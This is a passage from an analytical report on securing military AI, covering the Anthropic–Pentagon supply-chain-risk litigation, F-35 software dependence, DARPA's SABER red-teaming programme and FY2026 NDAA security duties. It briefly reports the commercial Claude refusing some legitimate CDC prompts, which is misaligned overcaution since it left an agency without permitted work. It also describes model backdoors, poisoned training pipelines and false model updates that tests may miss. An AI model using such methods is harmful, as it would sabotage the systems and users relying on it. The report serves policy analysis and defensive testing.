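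The account comes from Anthropic's head of public sector business, who had an interest in the outcome. It is still strong evidence, because the government and its contractors run these systems and could have contradicted him if he was wrong, but did not. Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the Pentagon's risk assessment, declared on 17 March that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from model updates. The government later wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern".

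Other customers have less protection. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect activity Anthropic considers harmful and sometimes intervene while the model is in use. In 2025 that version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency and its contractors to fix this. Nobody suggested sabotage, but a commercial model can decline an agency's legitimate work, and the agency then needs the supplier's help to change that.

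Michael also declared that Anthropic's leaders had said in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for permission to cross a red line. If this is accurate, an officer who followed the contract might have had to wait for an answer in the middle of an operation. The constraint would have been contractual, since Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its usage policy. Keeping the company away from the servers would not have removed the clause.

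### The next model

Developers cannot patch Claude like ordinary software. To change it, Anthropic trains a new model that completely replaces the old one. The government therefore argued instead that the company might deliver a "poisoned" successor.

At the hearing in Washington in May, Judge Gregory Katsas suggested that it hardly mattered whether the current model was safe, since "AI three months from now will be totally different from the AI of today". Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* reports that he also thought the concern about an unpredictable model would remain even if there were no kill switch. He had a point, because a military that wants the best available model has to keep accepting new ones from a supplier, and a static copy protects it only until the next model arrives.

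Anthropic answered that the Pentagon can test each model before installing it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the department and the cloud providers already do this. They give the new model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its responses with baselines and human answers. Anthropic does not run or supervise the tests. In his memo, Michael did not explain why the tests would fail to catch hidden biases or a gradual decline in the model's performance.

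How much these tests can catch depends on what the supplier has changed. If Anthropic trained a model to refuse a certain kind of military planning, testers who know what their users do could ask for that planning and see the refusal within minutes. Testers who kept the old model for comparison would also notice a general loss of quality. But the poisoning experiments suggest that ordinary tests would probably miss a backdoor, which gives some support to the government's worry about well-hidden sabotage.

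The same worry, however, applies to every other supplier. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and the court observed that many defence software vendors could try to slip an unwanted function into an update. The government's remaining argument was that Anthropic in particular could not be trusted, because it had criticised the department in public and insisted on its terms.

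A supplier's attitude is some evidence about the risk. A company that objects to a use of its model may well train the next version to refuse it, and Anthropic's training does restrict what Claude will do. But ordinary testing finds this kind of change most easily. Open disagreement is weaker evidence of secret sabotage, since a saboteur would have good reason to seem agreeable. And if a foreign intelligence service had placed someone inside a supplier, the Pentagon could not learn of it from the supplier's views on the contract.

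### Was the designation lawful?

Hegseth used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. The laws define supply chain risk in similar words, but much of the outcome depended on the differences.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person may do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate a product |
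| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin held that the first law targets covert acts and hacks, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly arguing about contract terms. She also found procedural failures. Hegseth had to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but the record contained only a bare statement that none were available. The department's rules required a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary, but it came from Michael, who was then negotiating the contract. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close". Lin concluded that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, violating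 the First Amendment, and had denied it due process.

The D.C. Circuit had already refused in April to suspend the second designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a fairly contained financial risk to one company against court control over how the military obtains AI during a war. In September the majority upheld the designation. Katsas wrote that "manipulate" requires no bad motive, so the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

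Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that by then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The majority thought it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates. It also accepted that the department could stop using Claude entirely instead of reviewing its uses system by system.

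Judge Karen Henderson dissented. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* summarises her argument that "manipulate" must take its meaning from the words around it, which describe hostile or deceptive acts. Otherwise, the government could designate any contractor that enforces a lawful restriction officials dislike. The article also warns that on the majority's reading, an ordinary developer who can push updates to an application could count as a risk.

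The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* supports the government's view that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk, whether or not it means harm. This is right as an engineering point, and a careful buyer would plan for it. But it seems too broad as a test for blacklisting, because almost every software supplier would meet it. A useful test would distinguish suppliers that can reach a deployed system from those that cannot, and the majority's reading does not make that distinction.

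The two courts disagree about the government's motives, since the D.C. Circuit found no causal link between Anthropic's speech and the ban. But neither court based its ruling on a finding that Anthropic could access a deployed model.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic argued in its petition that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably take the case, but the court had not yet decided.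 Going into December 2026, Anthropic had won a permanent injunction in California, while the other designation remained in force. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defence contractors to treat the restrictions as binding in the meantime.

### The F-35 and the "kill switch"

The F-35's foreign owners depend on software and data that the United States controls. The aircraft identifies threats using mission data files, which describe the radars and other emitters it is likely to encounter in a region. Most foreign operators get these files from laboratories at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. Partner countries help pay for and staff some of these laboratories. A separate American-run logistics system handles maintenance records and spare parts. In 2009 a US programme official told Reuters that no partner would receive the aircraft's source code.

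In March 2025, after Washington paused military aid and intelligence for Ukraine, a spokesman for the German defence company Hensoldt told the newspaper *Bild* that talk of a kill switch in the F-35 was more than a rumour. He added that the United States could ground the aircraft much more easily through the mission planning system. The Pentagon's F-35 programme office replied that there was no kill switch. Belgium's chief of defence said the F-35 was not a remote-controlled aircraft, and the Swiss defence ministry also denied that anyone could block it from outside.

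These denials come from the seller and from governments that had already chosen the aircraft, but nobody has published evidence that a kill switch exists. Foreign owners without the source code cannot completely rule one out themselves. Still, it would be strange for the United States to build a hidden switch, because an enemy who discovered it could use it against American pilots, and its exposure would badly damage future sales.

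The denials also do not address the more realistic worry that a government can withhold updates without any secret access. Remote disabling would take effect at once, and the owner would notice. If updates stopped, the aircraft would still fly, but its threat data would gradually go out of date, as a target recogniser's model would. Suppose, using an invented rate, that 2 percent of the emitters in a region change each month in ways the old files do not cover. About 11 percent of the library would be out of date after six months, and about 38 percent after two years. The real rate is secret and probably much higher in wartime. A lack of spare parts might ground the aircraft sooner than stale data would.

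The Pentagon and foreign customers have already had to wait a long time for F-35 software, even without a hostile supplier. The Pentagon stopped accepting new F-35s in July 2023 because a major upgrade was not ready. It resumed a year later with an interim version that was good enough for training but not for combat.

Israel has more independence than most F-35 buyers because it negotiated the right to install its own electronic systems and do more of its own maintenance. It can therefore respond to some new threats without waiting for updates from Florida. Few other buyers have the bargaining power to get such terms or the engineers to use them.

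Digital signatures and closed networks protect an owner from unwanted software changes, but they do not help an owner who wants a change and cannot get it. The Anthropic dispute was mostly about unwanted changes, while the F-35 debate, apart from the kill switch, was mostly about owners being unable to get changes they want. Some of the remedies for one problem make the other worse.

### What the customer can do, and what it costs

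The customer's most direct protection against remote interference is to hold the model's weights itself. It keeps the complete model and everything needed to run it on its own computers, and the supplier has no login. This is nearly automatic for a target recogniser that runs on a drone, because the model file has to be on board. Developers of large models may resist, since the weights are the most valuable thing they own and may be easier to steal from a customer's network than from theirs.

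Shutting the supplier out also prevents it from seeing or repairing faults. Anthropic cannot read the Pentagon's prompts, so it learns about a problem with Claude Gov only when the department reports it. With a hosted model, the developer might notice the same problem in its own monitoring and correct it for everyone the same day. The customer therefore needs its own staff to watch for errors and a quick, secure way to report them.

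Under controlled release, no update reaches the weapon until the customer has tested it and added its own signature. This would have stopped most of the interference that the government feared from Anthropic, though not a well-hidden backdoor. It also delays fixes. For example, a new camouflage net might make a drone recogniser miss one in ten of the 200 targets a fleet meets each day. If the ministry took five days to approve the supplier's corrected model, crews would miss about 100 targets while they waited.

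Quick approval for small repairs could suit the Army's command network, but it works badly for AI models, because even a minor correction may change a model's behaviour in ways unrelated to the fault. The ministry could instead automate the standard tests so that they run overnight. Its contract should also let it reinstall the previous version of the model without asking the supplier.

With escrow, a neutral third party keeps a copy of what the customer would need to maintain the model without the supplier, and hands it over if the supplier goes bankrupt or refuses to continue. As well as the model's weights, the customer would need the training code, the data, the labelling rules and the tools that fit the model to the drone's chip. An untested deposit may lack an essential file, so the customer's own engineers should rebuild the model from it once a year.

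Escrow suits small models. A ministry with competent staff could retrain a target recogniser on modest hardware, and Ukraine's Defence Ministry already holds the footage on which many of its suppliers train. Few ministries could afford the computing needed to train the successor to a leading language model, even with the complete training method, so escrow would give them little beyond the present model. Escrow does not slow routine fixes, but if the supplier leaves, a new team will probably take weeks to produce its first fix.

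A customer with a second supplier can switch. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors, and the Pentagon soon reached an agreement with OpenAI to use its models on classified networks. Even so, the department allowed 180 days for removing Claude from its systems, which is a long time in a war. Software built around one model often needs adjustment to work with another, and people have to retest everything that depends on the model.

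To switch faster, the customer has to keep the second model tested and ready, which means paying for two integrations and running every evaluation twice. If the number of testers stays the same, each supplier's fixes will wait longer for testing. The second model must also be unlikely to become unavailable for the same reason as the first, since two firms might refuse the same kind of mission or rent computers from the same cloud company. For a fighter such as the F-35, a second supplier means a different aircraft, and switching takes a decade or more.

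The cheapest protection is probably a contract that sets out what happens when the relationship ends. It could require the supplier to disclose what it has trained a model to refuse, give notice before it stops support, and provide corrections for a fixed period afterwards. Anthropic repeatedly offered to help the department move to another vendor. A buyer of AI-enabled weapons should get a written commitment to that kind of help, since a supplier under pressure from its own government may not be free to offer it later.

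## DARPA's programme to attack AI-enabled vehicles and drones in tests

A buyer's accuracy tests show little about how a new model would perform if an enemy tampered with its training data, sensors and surroundings. In March 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), a two-year programme in which a red team attacks military vehicles and drones in realistic exercises. By December 2026 DARPA had awarded contracts, but no results were public.

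### Why DARPA wanted field tests

Researchers showed as early as 2014 that someone who controls a model's input can manipulate its output. According to DARPA's *SABER* programme page, they have mostly tested such attacks in simulations or in settings far more tightly controlled than a battlefield. Because nobody had practically demonstrated the attacks in operational settings, DARPA considered the risk there largely unknown. It could turn out to be small.

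In SABER's solicitation to contractors, its manager, Army lieutenant colonel Bastian, identified two gaps in the earlier research. Experimenters often start with the model's weights and direct access to its inputs, so their results leave out the work an attacker would have to do to obtain them. They also tend to attack single images, whereas in the field the camera and the target both move, and the sensor processes each image before the model receives it.

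Bastian therefore treated laboratory results as an upper limit on what an attack might achieve. That seems right for any one technique but less certain for several used together. He said in DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) that nobody had fully explored such combinations.

The Pentagon already had a six-phase procedure for testing ordinary cybersecurity, which begins with understanding the requirements and ends with a mock attack on the system. In his briefing, Bastian showed only three counterparts for AI. Two were still concepts, and the third was limited to finding isolated flaws. There was no counterpart to the mock attack. The Pentagon also had no suitable test ground for AI red teams and no guidelines for certifying them.

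### The teams and their access

SABER divides the work among three groups:

- Research contractors develop the attack techniques, and one of them combines the techniques into a common toolkit.
- The developers of the vehicle and the drone provide their existing systems for testing.
- A government team plans the exercises, carries out the attacks with the contractors' help, and assesses the damage.

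The contractors and the government team together form the red team. They can place physical objects in the scene, exploit the model's weaknesses, break into computers, and use electronic warfare to interfere with sensors and signals.

The red team gets no passwords, model weights or pre-installed backdoors before an exercise. To alter a database, it first has to gain access to it. This is a much harder test than the Plymouth boat trial, where the researchers could edit the training files directly.

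According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), experiments will involve four levels of access. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's weights and design. In a gray-box attack, the attacker knows only some of this. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. DARPA does not define the fourth level, "hidden-box", but presumably the attacker cannot query the model at all. Some experiments may therefore give the red team information that it would otherwise have to steal.

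Comparing the levels could be one of the most useful parts of the programme for defenders, because it would help them decide how much to spend on protecting the weights. Spending a lot is justified if an attack works only when the attacker has the weights, but the money should go to other defences if the attack works just as well without them.

### The ground vehicle and the drone

Each of the two exercise series lasts nine months and has four experiments, at the end of months one, three, six and nine. Each experiment takes at least a week. The first experiment uses only existing tools, to give DARPA a baseline for judging the new ones.

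In the first series, an autonomous ground vehicle has to cross difficult terrain to reach a goal. It will probably carry ordinary and thermal cameras, GPS, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The red team tries to slow the vehicle by interfering with the models that interpret its surroundings. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian says such vehicles could deliver supplies and evacuate casualties, so the one in the test is not necessarily an AI-enabled weapon.

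The second series uses a rotary-wing drone (one with rotors, like a helicopter) on reconnaissance and strike missions. The drone's developers are adding AI so that it can finish a mission after jamming cuts off the operator. The red team tries to make those missions fail. The drone's models will probably have only cameras to work with, whereas the ground vehicle has other sensors that could contradict a false image.

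DARPA has not publicly named either system. One bidder assumed in a question that the ground vehicle came from RACER, DARPA's programme for fast off-road driving, and DARPA did not correct this in its answer. If the bidder was right, retraining would be an obvious point of attack. Inside Unmanned Systems' *DARPA’s RACER Program Crosses Finish Line* reports that RACER can adapt a model to new terrain in about a day, compared with weeks for earlier vehicles. Retraining that quickly would leave even less time for checks than the Navy's six-day updates.

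### What is outside the programme's scope

SABER tests models that interpret sensor data, such as target recognisers, and excludes generative models, which produce text or images. Bastian's reason was that industry already had red teams for generative models but was neglecting the older kind of machine learning used in battlefield systems. This focus suits current drones, which run small models, but SABER's results will be of little use in assessing a language model that helps an officer analyse intelligence.

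The red team may break into ordinary software only as a way of affecting the AI. For example, it may change the model's weights so that the vehicle steers badly, but it may not take over the steering directly. DARPA told bidders that the red team could also attack the pipelines that deliver models, on the same condition. The team could therefore send a false model through an update server, but not a false update that only stopped the engine.

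Improving defences is also outside the scope, although the red team will share what it learns with the systems' developers. A small programme probably has to choose between testing attacks and improving defences, but a successful attack does not show which protection would have stopped it. The organisers could find out with fairly little extra work by repeating an attack after adding one control, such as a check of the training files against stored hashes.

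### Will the developers train on poisoned data?

Each exercise includes a working copy of the process for training and retraining models. One bidder asked whether the vehicle's developers would definitely retrain on data the red team had poisoned. DARPA gave no guarantee, but said "we will test poisoned data pipelines".

There is a good argument against guaranteeing that the developers will train on the images. An enemy would have to get its images past the people and software that check incoming data, and a guarantee would leave those checks untested. But if the developers reject the batch, nobody learns how the model would have behaved after training on it.

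Suppose that poisoned data gets into the training set in one attempt out of five, and that the resulting backdoor works on the vehicle four times out of five. The whole attack then succeeds 16 percent of the time. A team that tried it twice would have about a 71 percent chance of failing both times, and might conclude that the backdoor itself did not work. It would be better to test the two steps separately as well as together, and to report both sets of results.

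### How DARPA measures the red team

DARPA calls its measure AI red team effectiveness, written here as R:

R = 1 / (θP·P + θT·T + θC·C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of creating and delivering the attack, each scaled to between 0 and 1. The three θ values, which add up to 1, are the weights given to these quantities (not model weights). A lower P, T or C gives a higher R, so attacks that are damaging, fast and cheap score highest.

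For an illustrative case, suppose an attack halves the ground vehicle's average speed from 20 to 10 kilometres an hour, so that P = 0.5. Let T = 0.4 and C = 0.3, with weights of 0.5 for performance and 0.25 each for time and cost. Then:

R = 1 / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.3) = 1 / 0.425 ≈ 2.35

DARPA wants R to exceed the baseline by 10 percent in the second experiment of each series, 20 percent in the third and 40 percent in the fourth. If the baseline were 2.35, the final target would be about 3.29. To reach it with time and cost unchanged, the red team would have to cut the vehicle's speed to about a quarter of normal. It could also reach the target without doing more damage by reducing the sum of T and C from 0.7 to about 0.21. A 40 percent rise in R would therefore not show whether the attacks had become more harmful or only quicker and cheaper.

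In the briefing slides, Bastian mistakenly divided the drone's failure rate under attack, rather than its success rate under attack, by its normal success rate. Suppose an attack reduces mission success from 80 to 20 percent. Under the solicitation's definition, P is 20 divided by 80, or 0.25. Under the slides' definition, P is the 80 percent failure rate divided by 80, or 1, which in the solicitation would mean the attack had no effect. The solicitation's definition is surely the intended one.

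The slides also call 1/R a proxy for operational security risk. But 1/R falls as attacks become more effective, so a lower number would mean greater danger, and a commander could easily mistake a low number for low risk.

### What the measure leaves out

The table applies the formula, with the same weights, to four invented attacks on the ground vehicle.

| Attack | P | T | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
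| Halves the vehicle's speed | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 2.35 |
| Has no effect, but is instant and free | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Stops the vehicle, but takes the maximum time and money | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.00 |
| Slow backdoor that stops the vehicle in one run out of 20 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.29 |

The second and third attacks get the same score, although one is useless and the other defeats the vehicle completely. Changing the weights would give them different scores, and DARPA expects to weight the two series differently. It also intends the measure to show a range of trade-offs, so P, T and C should be published separately wherever possible.

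The backdoor scores worst because it changes the vehicle's speed in only one of the 20 runs. An enemy might still want such an attack if that run were the one that mattered. The formula also penalises slow attackers, though delay may not matter much to an army that can wait.

The formula also leaves out stealth. If an attack stops the vehicle at once, the crew will notice and the developers will start looking for the cause, whereas a poisoned model may stay in use for months. DARPA told bidders that it would experiment with stealth in each exercise, but has not explained how it would score stealth. A simple addition would be to measure how long the developers take to notice a problem and how long they then take to find the bad data.

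R also does not measure how far an attack spreads. A physical patch affects the vehicles that pass it, while a poisoned training set can affect every vehicle that installs a model trained on it. Two attacks with the same P could therefore damage a fleet to very different degrees.

In the solicitation, Bastian gave an example of poisoning in which altered training data makes a model worse in one environment while it still performs well on test ranges. If the exercises took place only on such ranges, P would stay near 1 and the attack would appear to have failed. To see its effect, the organisers would have to test the model in the environment the red team had chosen.

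The red team could use the nine-month series to study delayed effects by poisoning some data at the first experiment and checking whether the attack still worked at the last, eight months and perhaps many rounds of retraining later. DARPA has not announced such a test.

### Contracts, timing and secrecy

BAE Systems won a $3.9 million contract in early February 2026, and Lockheed Martin won one for $4.7 million the same month, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May to develop attacks that use physical objects, with help from Scientific Systems Company. The three contracts total about $12.6 million, roughly an eighth of the Army's first award for the NGC2 prototype. None of these announcements identifies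 the contractor that will assemble the common toolkit.

DARPA had planned to start in November 2025, so the first awards came about three months late. If the 24 months began in February 2026, the ground vehicle experiments would fall in June, August and November 2026 and February 2027, and the drone series would run from March to November 2027. The red team may therefore have completed three of its eight experiments by December 2026, but DARPA has not publicly confirmed this.

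The results may stay secret. Everyone who takes part in the exercises needs a security clearance, and contractors need DARPA's approval before they publish anything. DARPA also told bidders that the programme's scope included ways of attacking an enemy's AI-enabled drones, which gives the United States a further reason to keep successful techniques secret.

Some secrecy is clearly justified, since a description of a working attack would help others copy it. But DARPA could publish how often each broad type of attack succeeded, and how much access the attackers had, without naming the vehicle or the method. Until it does, outsiders cannot tell whether the risk that DARPA called unknown in 2025 is large or small.

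### Other tests of military AI

SABER might add to two earlier efforts, the British boat trial at Plymouth and the US intelligence programme TrojAI, neither of which tested a weapon in use.

| | SABER | Plymouth boat trial | TrojAI contests |
|---|---|---|---|
| System tested | Military ground vehicle and drone | Small boat with the same model as a Royal Navy experimental boat | Models on the evaluators' computers |
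| Attacker's starting point | Usually no access | Access to the stored training data | Full control of the training |
| Realism of conditions | Planned to be as close to operations as possible | Real sea, sun and salt, with one camera | Laboratory and simulation |
| Main question | How much damage can a red team do, how fast and at what cost? | Can a poisoned model cause a collision? | Can a detector find a backdoor? |
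| Public results by December 2026 | None | Yes, but no success rates | Yes, in detail |

The Plymouth researchers tested a poisoned model at sea two years before DARPA announced SABER. Their test does not contradict DARPA's claim, because they did not have to break into the system. TrojAI's results are much better measured but provide much less evidence about moving vehicles. SABER could provide measured results from moving vehicles if it records success rates in the field.

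The Pentagon's existing red teams have more experience of real military networks, but public accounts of their work do not describe attacks on a model or its training data. SABER is meant to give such teams the techniques for these attacks. Its intended users include US Cyber Command, the Army office that runs threat simulations, and the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E. DOT&E would be well suited to run regular AI red-teaming, but after its staff cuts it may have too few people to do so.

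## Laws and official guidance on securing military AI

Nobody will automatically have to fix a weakness that DARPA's red team proves can be exploited. The United States has begun to write such duties into law. Three sections of its National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026, which took effect on 18 December 2025, deal with the security of military AI. All three bind the Pentagon, and one should eventually bind contractors. Much of the other official material is advice.

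### Three sections of the US defence act

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (U.S. Congress, 2025) requires the Pentagon to adopt a department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity within 180 days. The policy must cover model tampering, model extraction (theft by querying the model), data leaks, supply chain attacks, and two ways of manipulating language models through their inputs. It must also cover "model serialization attacks", in which a malicious model file runs code when a program loads it. The Pentagon must set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring, and train its staff to recognise these weaknesses. It must also report separately to Congress on its current practices and the gaps in them.

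*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (U.S. Congress, 2025) requires the Pentagon to develop a security framework that covers risks from insiders, counterfeit parts, data poisoning, tampering and theft. The framework applies to a model's weights, training data and source code, and to the software used to evaluate it. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists data poisoning under section 1512, but the statute names it in section 1513.

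*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (U.S. Congress, 2025) creates a team, led by the Pentagon's chief AI officer, to write a standard method for assessing AI models. The method must include performance standards, documentation, testing procedures and security requirements.

| Section | What the Pentagon must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1512 | Adopt an AI cybersecurity policy | 16 June 2026 |
| 1512 | Report to Congress on its practices and their gaps | 31 August 2026 |
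| 1513 | Update Congress on the security framework | 16 June 2026 |
| 1513 | Finish the framework and apply it to contractors | None |
| 1533 | Set up the assessment team | 1 June 2026 |
| 1533 | Complete the assessment method | 1 June 2027 |
| 1533 | Assess all major AI systems | 1 January 2028 |

The Pentagon must change its purchasing rules, the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), or "take other similar action" before Section 1513 obliges contractors to do anything. The new rules would apply to any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts AI under a Pentagon contract. A data-labelling firm that works for such a company has no contract with the Pentagon, so it would be bound only if the rules required the main contractor to pass the duty on.

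The section 1513 framework could take a long time to finalise. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* notes that the section sets no deadline for it. The Pentagon's existing security scheme for contractors, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), began with the defence act for fiscal 2020 and took years to finalise.

Congress also told the Pentagon to weigh the security benefits of new rules against how much they would slow AI development. In *The NDAA*, a commentary on the act, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) expect the department to favour speed. They cite a January 2026 memo in which Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that lobbied for section 1513, is more hopeful. Its *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* argues that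 purchasing rules will give vendors a commercial reason to design security in from the start. That seems right, but vendors will have that reason only once the rules exist.

### Will the law reach a small target recogniser?

Section 1513 of the act could make AI-enabled weapons a low priority for protection. It requires the Pentagon to give priority to the most capable AI systems, those of greatest interest to attackers. A leading language model fits this description better than a small recognition model on a cheap drone, although tampering with the drone's model could do more immediate harm. The section also requires protection in proportion to the damage that theft or tampering could cause, which gives the Pentagon grounds to include weapons.

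Section 1533 requires assessments only of "major" systems, which must have at least 500 users in the department each year, among other conditions. A new drone flown by 40 three-person crews would have 120 users and fall below the threshold. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the definition also excludes systems still in research or testing, and that some of the most powerful systems may have very few users. A threshold based on the harm a failure could cause would suit weapons better than a count of users.

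According to the Congressional Research Service, section 1532 of the act prohibits the Pentagon from using AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek, or from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea more generally, unless the secretary grants a waiver. The ban is easy to apply to a finished product, but it does not address models built in the United States with poisoned footage in their training data.

### Did the policy and the report appear?

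Neither the policy due on 16 June 2026 nor the report due on 31 August appears to be public, and drone makers cannot follow the policy if they have not seen it. About three weeks before the August deadline, the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* noted that the department still owed Congress the report. The Pentagon may have met both deadlines, because the act requires it to send the report to two congressional committees but does not require it to publish either document.

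The Pentagon issued a related instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports that teams that use AI to write software must have a person approve any change the AI makes to functions critical for security or safety. They must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test the software. The instruction is binding within the department, but it mainly covers AI used as a programming tool. It would require a record of the coding assistant that helped write a drone's autopilot, but not necessarily of the footage used to train the drone's recognition system.

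Contract terms on other aspects of AI have moved faster. NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, came out during the dispute over Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk. It orders national security agencies to use contract clauses to ensure that no company or adversary can disable or materially modify an AI system they use, as Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* explains. Such a clause can stop a supplier from keeping remote access, but it cannot stop an intruder, who is not a party to the contract.

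In October the Pentagon also issued standard contract language on political neutrality in language models. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* describes a provision that gives a contractor 15 business days to answer a written notice about a suspect output. The neutrality rules show that the department can write detailed AI clauses quickly when it wants to, but the security clauses under section 1513 have no known date.

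### The fiscal 2027 act

Congress had still not finished the defence act for fiscal year 2027 in late November 2026. The House passed its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, but the Senate had failed to begin debate on its own version on 14 July. After the November elections, The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the act's future uncertain. Senator Tim Kaine, quoted in Defense Daily's *Kaine*, expected Congress to settle the act together with defence spending.

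The House version would create a programme to record, analyse and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department. This could be the most useful addition for defenders, because little is known about attacks on military models. If two units each saw a recogniser miss the same marked vehicle, they might dismiss it as bad luck, but an analyst with both reports could connect them. The programme would work best if crews could report odd behaviour without having to prove an attack.

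MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* describes two more House proposals. One would speed up the security approval and deployment of models on the department's AI platforms. The other would extend a trial of near-real-time cyber monitoring to at least three more weapon platforms and continue it until September 2028. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*, the Senate committee wants all the armed services to be consistent in how they apply the Risk Management Framework, the Pentagon's general procedure for judging and approving a system's security. That should help suppliers who now have to satisfy several versions of the procedure.

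A separate Senate bill from October would add reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). None of these proposals had become law by late November.

### What the Pentagon's tailoring guide recommends

The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) gives the most detailed public advice on securing a military model from design to disposal. It adapts the Risk Management Framework to AI and applies to weapons and autonomous vehicles as well as office systems. The department describes the contents as guidance and best practices, though many of the policies the guide cites are binding.

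Under the guide, security staff should join the project at the design stage, before anyone buys data or software. The team should write a data security plan, document where the data came from and how reliable it is, and put security standards into its contracts. Suppliers should meet the same standards as the organisation that will use the system. The guide also calls for tests in realistic, contested conditions, which DARPA is now attempting.

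**Training.** The guide distinguishes three ways to poison a model: adding data to the training set, changing existing data or labels, and altering the learning process itself. It recommends limited access, encryption, checks on the data's provenance and integrity, and logs of who did what. It also recommends that the team monitor training to make sure it uses the right data. Such monitoring, like in-toto's signed records, would catch a swapped dataset but not false labels in the approved one.

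A model can be released without its own authority to operate, but the team assesses it separately and adds the evidence to the approval file of the system that runs it. The evidence includes the model's source, how it was trained, scan and test results and, where applicable, a software bill of materials. If a scan finds a serious flaw in the surrounding software, the team fixes it and retests the model, because the fix may have changed how the model behaves.

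Installing a new model on an approved system usually doesn't require a new approval unless the risk has changed. This suits a drone fleet whose recognition model changes every few weeks. But the approving official has to decide whether the risk has changed, and a well-hidden backdoor doesn't show up in the evidence the official reviews.

**Use and monitoring.** Before release, the team should define the conditions under which it will retrain the model. Afterwards, it should watch for unexpected behaviour and for junk data that someone may be sending to influence the results. It should scan again whenever it adds a model and review the security controls at least once a year. An official may decide not to monitor a system but has to justify this in writing. The guide leaves thresholds for acceptable performance to the chief AI officer and the system's owners, so two programmes could respond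 very differently to the same drop in accuracy.

At disposal, the owner destroys the weights, data and test results along with the equipment. An army can do this for a retired drone but rarely for one that has crashed behind enemy lines.

An appendix lists about 200 controls for the development stage alone, from which each programme chooses. Many are directly relevant, such as requiring two people to approve a change, but others, such as privacy notices, make little sense for a model that recognises tanks. A few need reconciling. For example, one control requires removing previous versions of software after an update, while another requires keeping previous configurations so that the team can return to them. A drone maker could satisfy both by deleting flawed releases from its aircraft and keeping an archived copy for investigators.

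The guide does not apply to systems already in operation, though the department encourages owners to use it when they upgrade them. It became binding in September 2026 for Pentagon organisations that develop proprietary software, which may use only AI tools that meet its requirements, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The model inside a weapon is still subject to the general approval process.

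### Guidance from the NSA and its allies

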